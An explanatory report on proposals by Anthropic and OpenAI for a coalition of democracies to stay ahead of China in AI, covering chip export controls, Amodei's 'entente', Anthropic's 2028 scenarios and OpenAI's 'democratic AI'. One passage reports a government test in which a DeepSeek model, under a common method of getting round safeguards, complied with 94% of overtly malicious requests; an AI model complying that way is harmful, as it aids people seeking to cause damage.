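# AI Companies' Proposals for a Coalition of Democracies to Stay Ahead of China

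## Who wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI, and why?

Since 2024, the heads of leading American AI companies have urged the United States and its allies to work together to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. The best-known advocates are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their plans differ in tone and in what they offer other countries, but both men argue that advanced AI will soon determine which countries hold military and economic power, and that democracies must therefore have it first.

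Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), asked readers to imagine a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, drone manufacture and intelligence, and still have more than half left over. He wrote that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. In a *Washington Post* op-ed in July 2024, Altman had argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the technology or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench themselves, with "no third option", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*.

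Amodei worries as much about what a dictatorship could do at home. Autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would remove that limit, and that a population without powerful AI of its own would find such a government very hard to overthrow. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) adds that a comfortable lead over China would leave time for caution. If American and Chinese companies are nearly tied, it argues, each will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

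The strongest evidence for these claims comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. According to the company, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model before anyone else would clearly benefit. The larger claim, that better models lead to economic and military dominance, rests mostly on analogies and scenarios. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but called the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked why it left out manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances.

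### The companies and the government

Amodei trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, his interviewer raised the cynical view that the talk of a mission is marketing. At OpenAI, Altman shares the advocacy with Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Lehane promoted a programme that helps other countries build on OpenAI's technology, and said the world would soon "have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]".

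Both companies stand to gain from what they recommend, because they sell to governments and compete with Chinese developers, whom export controls hold back. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. This interest doesn't make the companies' argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence. Amodei concedes part of the point by including AI companies in his January 2026 list of those who might misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies fourth, behind democracies that are competitive in AI and non-democratic countries with large data centres.

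Neither man can put the plan into effect himself. A company can publish essays, lobby, choose its customers and decide where to build, but only governments can refuse an export licence, sign a treaty or promise to defend an ally, and they often want something different. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) gives an example. Amodei published his call for democracies to share the benefits of AI among themselves on 11 June 2026, and the next day the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

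President Trump shares the aim of staying ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). He concludes from this that the United States must not slow down, whereas Amodei now wants a managed slowdown that keeps the lead. An AI executive and an American official who both speak of beating China may therefore have quite different policies in mind.

### Compute and the chips behind it

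Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build them. A company trains one by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then needs more chips for inference, which means answering users' requests. Chips and data centres are together known as compute. For more than a decade, researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, a pattern called scaling laws. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building the best models and putting them to wide use.

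No country makes these chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them on silicon wafers. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor supply data fast enough to prevent it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of that memory.

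China has capable chip designers and manufacturers, such as Huawei and SMIC, but it has no EUV machines and makes little high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total processing performance output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The same paper includes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Both figures are projections, and Anthropic is campaigning for tighter restrictions. Still, it is hard to dispute that China has less compute, and Anthropic says Chinese executives name compute as their main constraint.

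This geography makes a coalition look feasible. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have jurisdiction over the companies that matter, and all five are democracies. Three of them have defence treaties with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American arms. If the five agree, they can offer the best chips to countries that join them and withhold them from countries that don't. In June 2026, Amodei proposed such a coalition, whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and together deny them to adversaries.

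The same geography makes it hard for the United States to act alone. It can forbid Nvidia to sell to China, but the Dutch government regulates ASML's exports. American law also covers some foreign products that contain American technology, but the United States has lost some goodwill by using that power.

### The export controls since October 2022

American governments were using this position well before the companies wrote about it. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never shipped one there. The broad controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department under President Biden began requiring licences to export to China either equipment for making advanced chips or AI chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. The department would normally refuse these licences.

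Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100, exceeded the limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise much the same. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test, which brought those chips under the controls too. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the new rules. Allies had meanwhile restricted chipmaking equipment. Japan's restrictions on 23 kinds of tool took effect in July 2023, and that September the Netherlands began to require export licences for the more advanced of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls.

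Policy on chips then became less steady. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to AI chips. The second Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Anthropic credits "decisive policy action across the last three presidential administrations", which describes the controls on chipmaking equipment better than the record on chips.

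Supporters of chip sales to China argue that America wins when the whole world, China included, builds on American technology. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. His main opponent inside the industry is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the two "have been on opposite sides all year" over China. Companies that sell models and companies that sell chips stand to lose different things, so the industry does not have a single position.

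The controls also leave gaps. They cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Smugglers also bring restricted chips into China. Developers can also make up for scarce compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

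### The main texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had set out most of the argument a month before Altman's op-ed. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency and judged it plausible that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Automated researchers would then speed up AI research, and systems far beyond human ability might follow within about a year. He argued that whoever had these systems first would hold a decisive military advantage. He also argued for a lead on safety grounds, because the leader could stop to deal with dangers if it were two years ahead of China, but not if it were only two months ahead.

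Aschenbrenner also proposed a coalition. An inner alliance of democracies would build the technology together, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries would receive the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits, as in the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Once China saw that it would lose, Washington would offer it a deal. Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington read the essay, and the companies' later publications contain much of the same reasoning. The essay differs from them on who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the project by about 2028, while Altman and Amodei assume that private companies will keep building the models. Like them, he had money at stake, since he was starting an investment firm focused on AI.

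Altman's op-ed followed in July. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said that his argument wasn't new but his requests were more detailed. They included tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, and a policy on AI exports. That October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, in which he called the coalition plan an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the idea, noted that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, used the same word and that the strategy was "gaining traction in US and allied circles".

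In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) began offering its version to foreign governments as OpenAI for Countries. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to his 2024 essay. Anthropic's *2028* followed in May, and Amodei's policy essay in June.

By the autumn, Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to slow capability gains so that safety work could keep up. He still wanted democracies to lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in the same essay he backs restrictions on chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation. He repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls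 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) dates that second essay to 30 November.

| Date | Text | By | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Op-ed in the *Washington Post* | Altman | A US-led coalition must make democratic AI prevail over authoritarian AI |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei | Democracies gain an AI advantage, reward countries that join them and face down the rest |
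| May 2025 | OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | OpenAI helps other countries build data centres and adopt its "democratic AI" |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | Sell China no chips, arm democracies with AI and limit what they may do with it at home |
| May 2026 | *2028* | Anthropic | Tighter controls now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | A coalition shares the chip supply chain inside and denies it outside |
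| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Slow the gains in capability, first at home and then by agreement abroad |
| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | Write the slowdown into law, talk to China about safety and keep the export controls |

### The security dilemma, reassurance and signals

These texts are mainly for readers in Washington and allied capitals, but officials in Beijing can read them too. International relations scholars have terms for the trouble this can cause.

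The American political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that feels unsafe arms itself, finds allies, or cuts a rival off from useful technology. It may only want safety, but the rival can see only the weapons, alliances and embargoes, not the intentions behind them. The rival then takes precautions of its own, which alarm the first state. Both can end up less secure than when they began, even if neither meant to attack. The idea doesn't fit a rivalry in which one side does plan to dominate, because the other side's fear is then correct, and it is hard for any government to tell the two situations apart.

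Reassurance is the attempt to break the spiral by convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack, dominate or exploit it. Words alone seldom work, because a hostile state would say the same things. Theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would be unlikely to take, because it would give up too much. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which he would have wanted to keep there if he were planning to invade the West.

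In *2028*, Anthropic asks Washington to keep China one to two years behind in AI, and also writes that it hopes "for peaceful relations between China and the world". That hope may well be sincere, but Anthropic could have written the same sentence if it were not, so a reader in Beijing cannot tell from the sentence alone.

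## How does Anthropic's chief executive expect an AI lead to give democracies leverage?

Amodei expects that a lead in AI would deter other governments from fighting the democracies and make them want what the democracies have. He first described this in October 2024, in a short passage of his long essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he offered it only as his "current guess". Over the next twenty months, he and Anthropic developed the idea into a programme of policies and changed parts of it.

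### Why he fears autocratic AI

Amodei thinks AI will tend to improve health wherever people can get it, but in 2024 he wrote that he saw no strong reason to believe it would favour democracy or peace by itself. American policymakers once believed, wrongly, that free trade would make China more liberal. Many people believed that the internet would weaken dictators, but it may have helped them. AI is likely to improve surveillance and propaganda, which autocrats rely on. Amodei concluded that AI will favour democracy only if people fight for that outcome.

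Amodei's essay of January 2026 is more specific about the danger, describing four tools that a government could use to seize or keep power. Swarms of millions of armed drones, directed by AI, could defeat any army and follow every citizen. AI surveillance could break into computers everywhere, read people's messages to one another and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI agent that had known someone for years could reshape that person's opinions. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise the government on strategy, including how best to use the other three tools. Amodei worries most about China because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI. He expects Chinese citizens to suffer most.

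Amodei also answered people who think these fears are exaggerated. Some argue that a country facing conquest by drones could threaten nuclear retaliation. He replied that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He added that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point that clearly called for a nuclear response. Others expect defences to keep up, with drones shooting down drones and AI protecting networks. He agreed, but only for countries whose AI is about as good as the attacker's.

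The remaining possibility is a balance of power, in which several countries have powerful AI and none can overpower the rest. Amodei doubts it would be stable, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small advantage might grow. Even if the balance held, he wrote, each autocracy could keep repressing its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Amodei acknowledges that much of this is speculative. He says nuclear deterrence may continue to work, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. His point about repression has the largest consequences for policy. Parity could be enough for a government that feared only attack, but it would do nothing for people living under an autocracy, so Amodei wants the democracies to be well ahead.

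### The steps of the entente

Amodei's plan concerns what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. Democracies would first secure the chip supply chain for themselves and stop, or at least delay, adversaries from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them. This works only if compute remains the main limit on AI, the governments that control the supply act together, and China can't build its own supply before powerful AI arrives. The controls don't have to last forever, because Amodei asked for a "clear advantage (even just a temporary one)".

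Meanwhile, the coalition's companies train larger models on more chips as fast as they can. This step assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models, and that companies can move this fast without losing control of what they build. Max Tegmark's reply, *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month, rejects the second assumption outright.

Better models then have to become military power, which Amodei called the stick. For that to happen, somebody has to use them to design drones, run factories and plan operations. Anthropic has since claimed that a government with a new model could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Amodei was more cautious about AI's effects in general, acknowledging in a footnote to his January 2026 essay that many of powerful AI's consequences for society might arrive a few years after the technology. If military consequences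 are among them, a lead of a year or two could end before it had changed the balance of forces.

The coalition would offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei wrote that, if all goes well, AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. But these benefits give the coalition leverage only if it can withhold them. A country that can copy a new drug, or download a good enough open-weight model from a Chinese developer, may get much of what it wants without joining.

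As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, because each new member takes away a possible trading partner or ally. Eventually they do better by taking the same terms than by refusing them. A government that joins gets the benefits of AI but gives up competing with the democracies. One that stays out keeps its ambitions but goes without many of the benefits and faces a stronger opponent. Joining looks better only to a government that values prosperity and safety above its freedom to compete. That government must also trust the coalition to keep its promises later, when the government is no longer strong enough to insist on them.

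Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, shortly after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. Amodei warned that this outcome would be very difficult to achieve and would require close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as very good judgement about when to threaten and when to offer incentives.

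Amodei suggested that the lead would also let democracies provide people under autocratic governments with information and AI services that those governments lacked the technical means to block. As an example, he imagined a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović in everyone's pocket. Popović helped to overthrow Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on a population.

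This part of the plan is hard to combine with the bargain. The coalition would ask a ruling party to stop competing in return for benefits, while giving that party's citizens a tool for removing it. A party that cared mainly about staying in power would have little reason to think the bargain made it better off. The bargain makes more sense if the rulers put national prosperity first, or if they believe they will lose power anyway.

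### RAND's word and Eisenhower's programme

Amodei took the name from the RAND Corporation. He said in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the strategy he described. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title since, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was RAND's and how much was his. Amodei has stayed in touch with RAND, and in his policy essay of June 2026 he thanked Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, among others for their comments.

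*Entente* is French for an understanding, and diplomats use it for an arrangement looser than an alliance. The best-known example is the Entente Cordiale of 1904, in which Britain and France settled their colonial disputes without promising to fight for each other. The word suits a plan in which governments coordinate their policies but keep their own armies. It also has a less comfortable association, because Britain, France and Russia were known as the Entente when they went to war with Germany in 1914.

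Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei took Atoms for Peace as his model for sharing the benefits, though he called his plan only "a bit analogous" to it. President Eisenhower announced the programme at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered other countries research reactors, nuclear fuel and training, which they promised to use only for peaceful purposes. The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites.

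Both plans offer peaceful benefits in exchange for restraint, but Eisenhower asked for less. Countries didn't have to support democracy to take part, and Franco's Spain and the Shah's Iran both joined. The programme also didn't persuade the Soviet Union, the main adversary, to stop competing. The Soviets became a founding member of the agency, but they kept building nuclear weapons and supplied reactors to their own allies. Some of the help also ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. AI may be even harder to confine to peaceful uses, because the same model can help both a biologist and a weapons designer.

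### DeepSeek and the case for controls

In January 2025, three months after the essay, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The release seemed to undermine the plan's first step. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei responded within days in an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

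He argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what one should have expected. Developers learn every year to get the same performance from less compute, by his estimate about a quarter as much. The model on which DeepSeek built R1 performed about as well as American models that were seven to ten months older, so it should have cost less. He also doubted that DeepSeek had managed with few chips, citing reports that it had about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation. He thought that DeepSeek had bought some before the United States banned them, that others were still legal to sell, and that smugglers had probably supplied the rest.

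Amodei argued that cheaper training would not make chips less important, because companies would spend the savings on better models. He expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China obtained that many chips, he expected both it and the United States to have powerful AI. He feared that China would come out ahead in this "bipolar" world, because it could direct more talent, money and industry to military uses. If China couldn't obtain them, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He thought they might then make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

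The 2024 essay raised the possibility of a durable advantage without explaining what would make it last. Amodei even wrote in a footnote that AI's help in building better AI would probably matter less than readers might imagine. A year after the DeepSeek essay, this feedback loop was central to his argument. He reported that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and thought that in as little as one or two years it might build its successor without human help.

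In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei also said that he wanted to prevent China from dominating others militarily, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. This makes the plan less harsh, but it also weakens the incentive to join the coalition, because a government has little reason to join for benefits it will get anyway. He has never said exactly which benefits he would reserve for members.

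### Limits on the democracies themselves

In January 2026 Amodei discussed what democracies might do with such tools at home. He still wanted to arm democracies, but compared them to an immune system, which the body needs to fight disease but which can also attack it. He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

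He applies this rule to the four tools he fears. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda always wrong, and would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent them. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Ukraine, for instance, already depends on drones, though most are not fully autonomous. He mainly fears that a few people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he wants closer oversight, perhaps by courts or legislatures as well as the executive. Once democracies had accepted such limits, they could try to turn them into an international taboo. He would treat some of the worst uses as crimes against humanity.

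The rule strengthens the coalition's claim to be different from its adversaries. But it mainly limits what governments do to their own people and leaves them much freer abroad. In the same essay, Amodei wanted AI to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised the idea that autocracy might be unacceptable to people once powerful AI exists. If so, the restraint he asks of the democracies would not assure an autocratic government that it could survive.

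In the January essay, Amodei also wanted the lead to buy time for safety, as Aschenbrenner had. He saw no way to persuade autocracies to stop building AI, and he was sceptical of most international cooperation on it, except perhaps on biological weapons. But he thought that denying autocracies chips could slow them for a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build AI more carefully. In a footnote, he ruled out a longer delay because China would eventually make its own chips.

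Using the lead for safety work would reduce any leverage it gives democracies over Beijing. If American companies spend six months on safety work while Chinese companies carry on, the lead shrinks by up to six months. Amodei wanted democracies to move slowly enough to be careful but fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. Whether they can do both depends on how long the lead is and how much time safety work takes, and he gave no figure for either. By the autumn, his essays on pacing were mostly about how to use the time.

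### The two scenarios of *2028*

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. The company estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead at the time, but said that such estimates are uncertain.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. The first and most important is intelligence, meaning which country develops the most capable models. Domestic adoption is how well companies and public bodies use models, and global distribution is whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on. The fourth, resilience, is whether a country can stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. The paper says little more about resilience, although a government facing mass unemployment might struggle to act on the other three. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish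 line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects the competition to continue.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls, and as a result the American lead is as long as Anthropic wants and still growing. When an American company releases a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese firms sell only to a small group of autocracies. Democracies have made their networks harder to attack, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression.

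Anthropic expects such a lead to reinforce itself. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Its models then take over more of the research. A clear lead also makes the United States a more attractive diplomatic partner, and new partners enlarge the market for American AI and the group of countries that sets the rules for it. This gives the United States leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

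In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from AI because its companies, agencies and armed forces have adopted it faster. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, using older chips and second-tier models that are cheap and good enough for many customers. These data centres give the Chinese government influence over the countries that depend on them.

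To reach the first scenario, Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers:

- **Close the loopholes on compute.** The government should spend more on enforcement, stop smuggling, and restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres as well as their access to chipmaking equipment. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
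- **Stop unauthorised distillation.** Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Congress could make clear that this is illegal, and American companies could share information about it with one another and with the government.
- **Export American AI.** If other countries build on American chips and models now, Chinese suppliers will find it harder to win them over later.

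The two scenarios make the choice look simple because American policy decides the outcome in each. They leave out two other possibilities. In one, the United States tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, through better algorithms or its own chips. In the other, the United States is two years ahead, but China would rather accept the consequences than bargain. The second possibility matters more for leverage because the plan would fail even though the policies had secured the lead.

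Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. It says these are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead, because a lead gives Americans more influence over safety in China. Anthropic makes a fair case that Chinese safety practice is weaker. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common method of getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

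Those figures are a reason to hold talks, but they don't show that China would concede more if it were further behind. Anthropic gives no example of a negotiation that went well because the other side was behind. Some of the best-known Cold War cases suggest the opposite. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

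### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei's policy essay followed four weeks later and came closest to describing an organisation. Amodei gave the coalition six tasks.

| Area | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries |
| Safety | Adopt compatible rules on the dangers of AI and track people who misuse it |
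| Benefits | Spread AI's economic gains faster among members and help to bring them to developing countries |
| Mutual defence | Defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI |
| Repression | Reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home |
| Economy | Coordinate support for workers and economic stability if AI destroys jobs |

The coalition would extend to other countries the policies Amodei recommended for the United States. He modeled his safety proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would check the most powerful systems for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block the release of a system that failed. If members' rules were compatible, companies could comply more easily and regulators could learn from one another.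 Members could also agree on how to test and approve medicines developed with AI, so that patients got them sooner.

Mutual defence covers joint efforts to produce enough cyberdefences and drones, secure computing for classified work, and shared intelligence. This is a weaker commitment than NATO's, because Amodei did not say that members would have to fight if another were attacked. That difference could matter more to Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, than anything else on the list.

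To meet the standard on repression, members would need safeguards like those Amodei proposed for Americans. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would have to oversee autonomous weapons, and police could not use them. Governments could no longer buy personal data in bulk from private companies and analyse it. Anyone facing action by the government would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. The United States, which Amodei expects to lead the coalition, doesn't meet this standard yet. He pointed out that current US law lets the government buy such data, so the country would first have to change its own laws.

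The terms of entry had also changed since 2024. The original entente offered benefits to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. The June coalition would start with like-minded democracies, then admit others "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. This suggests that a monarchy or one-party state might be able to join without holding free elections if it gave up using AI for repression and followed the common rules. That would make it easier to recruit countries such as the Gulf states, which have money and energy for large data centres. Amodei had warned in January against putting very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, so he would presumably want strict conditions.

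Amodei expects, much as he did in 2024, that joining the coalition would become steadily more attractive than staying out. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join", he wrote. If that proved impossible, the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained committed to repression.

China could therefore join in principle, but Amodei did not say how. He named no body that would judge applications, or inspect members as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. He also did not say whether the chip controls would end when a country changed its behaviour or only when it changed its system of government. The Chinese government would need these details to test the offer.

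## What does OpenAI mean by "democratic AI", and what does it offer other countries?

OpenAI's plan is mainly to supply the rest of the world with American AI, so that as many governments as possible build on it before they build on Chinese AI. Since May 2025, OpenAI has offered governments a package for doing so. Altman and his colleagues have written much less than Amodei about bargaining with adversaries.

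### Altman's op-ed of July 2024

To support his claim that there is "no third option", Altman wrote that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would keep most of the benefits for themselves, build new cyberweapons and force companies to share user data. As Ma reported, Altman thought the United States was ahead because its political system left companies and researchers free to innovate, but warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up.

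The claim conflates who builds the best models with how governments use them. A democracy could lead in AI and still use it to spy on its own citizens, which is why Amodei wants limits on its use at home. A country other than the US or China could buy AI from both.

Altman made four proposals, which Axios (2024) published in extracts alongside an interview:

- Companies and the government should develop better defences for data centres, so that hackers can't steal training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so one theft could erase a lead.
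- The United States should build far more data centres and power plants. Altman argued that laying fibre-optic cable early had kept the country at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
- Washington should adopt a "commercial diplomacy" for AI. It would clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, and settle which chips, training data and code companies may keep in data centres abroad.
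- The world needs new institutions to set norms for AI. Altman suggested two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

The IAEA and ICANN have little in common. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and belongs to its member governments, including China's and Russia's. ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. The US government set it up in 1998 and supervised part of its work until 2016. An AI agency like the IAEA could inspect Chinese data centres only if China joined, which is hard to combine with a plan for beating China. A body like ICANN could start with the United States in charge and give other countries a say later.

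By the following March, OpenAI was asking for something narrower. In the company's submission on the White House's planned AI strategy, Lehane (2025) asked Washington to speak for American companies in international standards bodies and to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI firms.

Several readers of the op-ed thought Altman was asking for favours. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to present the AI industry as a national champion that deserves subsidies. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* found his worries about authoritarian control reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for raising OpenAI's profits. The 2025 submission, in which Lehane backed tax credits, loans and government guarantees for data centres, supports Bade's reading.

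### What the definition rules out

Altman did not define democratic AI precisely. OpenAI did so in early 2025, and Lehane repeated the definition in his submission. It has three parts:

- a free market, with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow common-sense safety standards;
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens, or threaten or coerce other states.

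Chinese AI developers compete fiercely with one another, often on price, so the free-market criterion excludes less than it seems to. Lehane objected that the Chinese state subsidises and controls DeepSeek. But he also wanted subsidies for American data centres and a coordinated worldwide ban on Huawei's chips, so the competition he had in mind was among companies from approved countries.

Requiring that users be free to direct AI excludes Chinese chatbots, because Chinese law requires them to censor political topics, but it doesn't clearly exclude Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, run it on their own machines and retrain it to discuss topics its makers trained it to avoid. ChatGPT users can't change the underlying model. OpenAI released open-weight models of its own in August 2025, though not its best ones.

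The limit on governments is the most demanding part. If OpenAI applied it strictly, it would have to turn away any government that uses AI to watch its critics, perhaps including some democracies. Two months after the submission, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries and gave a shorter version that mentioned amassing control but left out threatening or coercing other states, the part that would have limited what a partner, or the United States, could do abroad. The company offered this version only as examples, so it may not have meant to drop anything.

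Neither version requires elections, independent courts or a free press. OpenAI defines democratic AI by how people and governments use the technology, so a monarchy could qualify and an elected government could fail. Whether a country qualifies therefore depends heavily on who applies the definition. Lehane wanted countries to commit to democratic principles "set out by the US government", which would leave that judgment to Washington.

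### Three tiers of countries

Lehane's submission partly responded to the Biden administration's three-tier rule on AI chips. The rule put Poland, Switzerland and Israel in the middle tier, with the same limits as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI had a good argument that this treated friendly democracies badly. It proposed keeping the three tiers but changing which countries belonged in each.

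| Tier | Countries | What OpenAI proposed |
|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and countries that commit to democratic AI and are unlikely to let chips leak | No national caps on compute, but security rules and a ban on Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips |
| II | Only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III | Sales under stricter security, with a clear route to Tier I |
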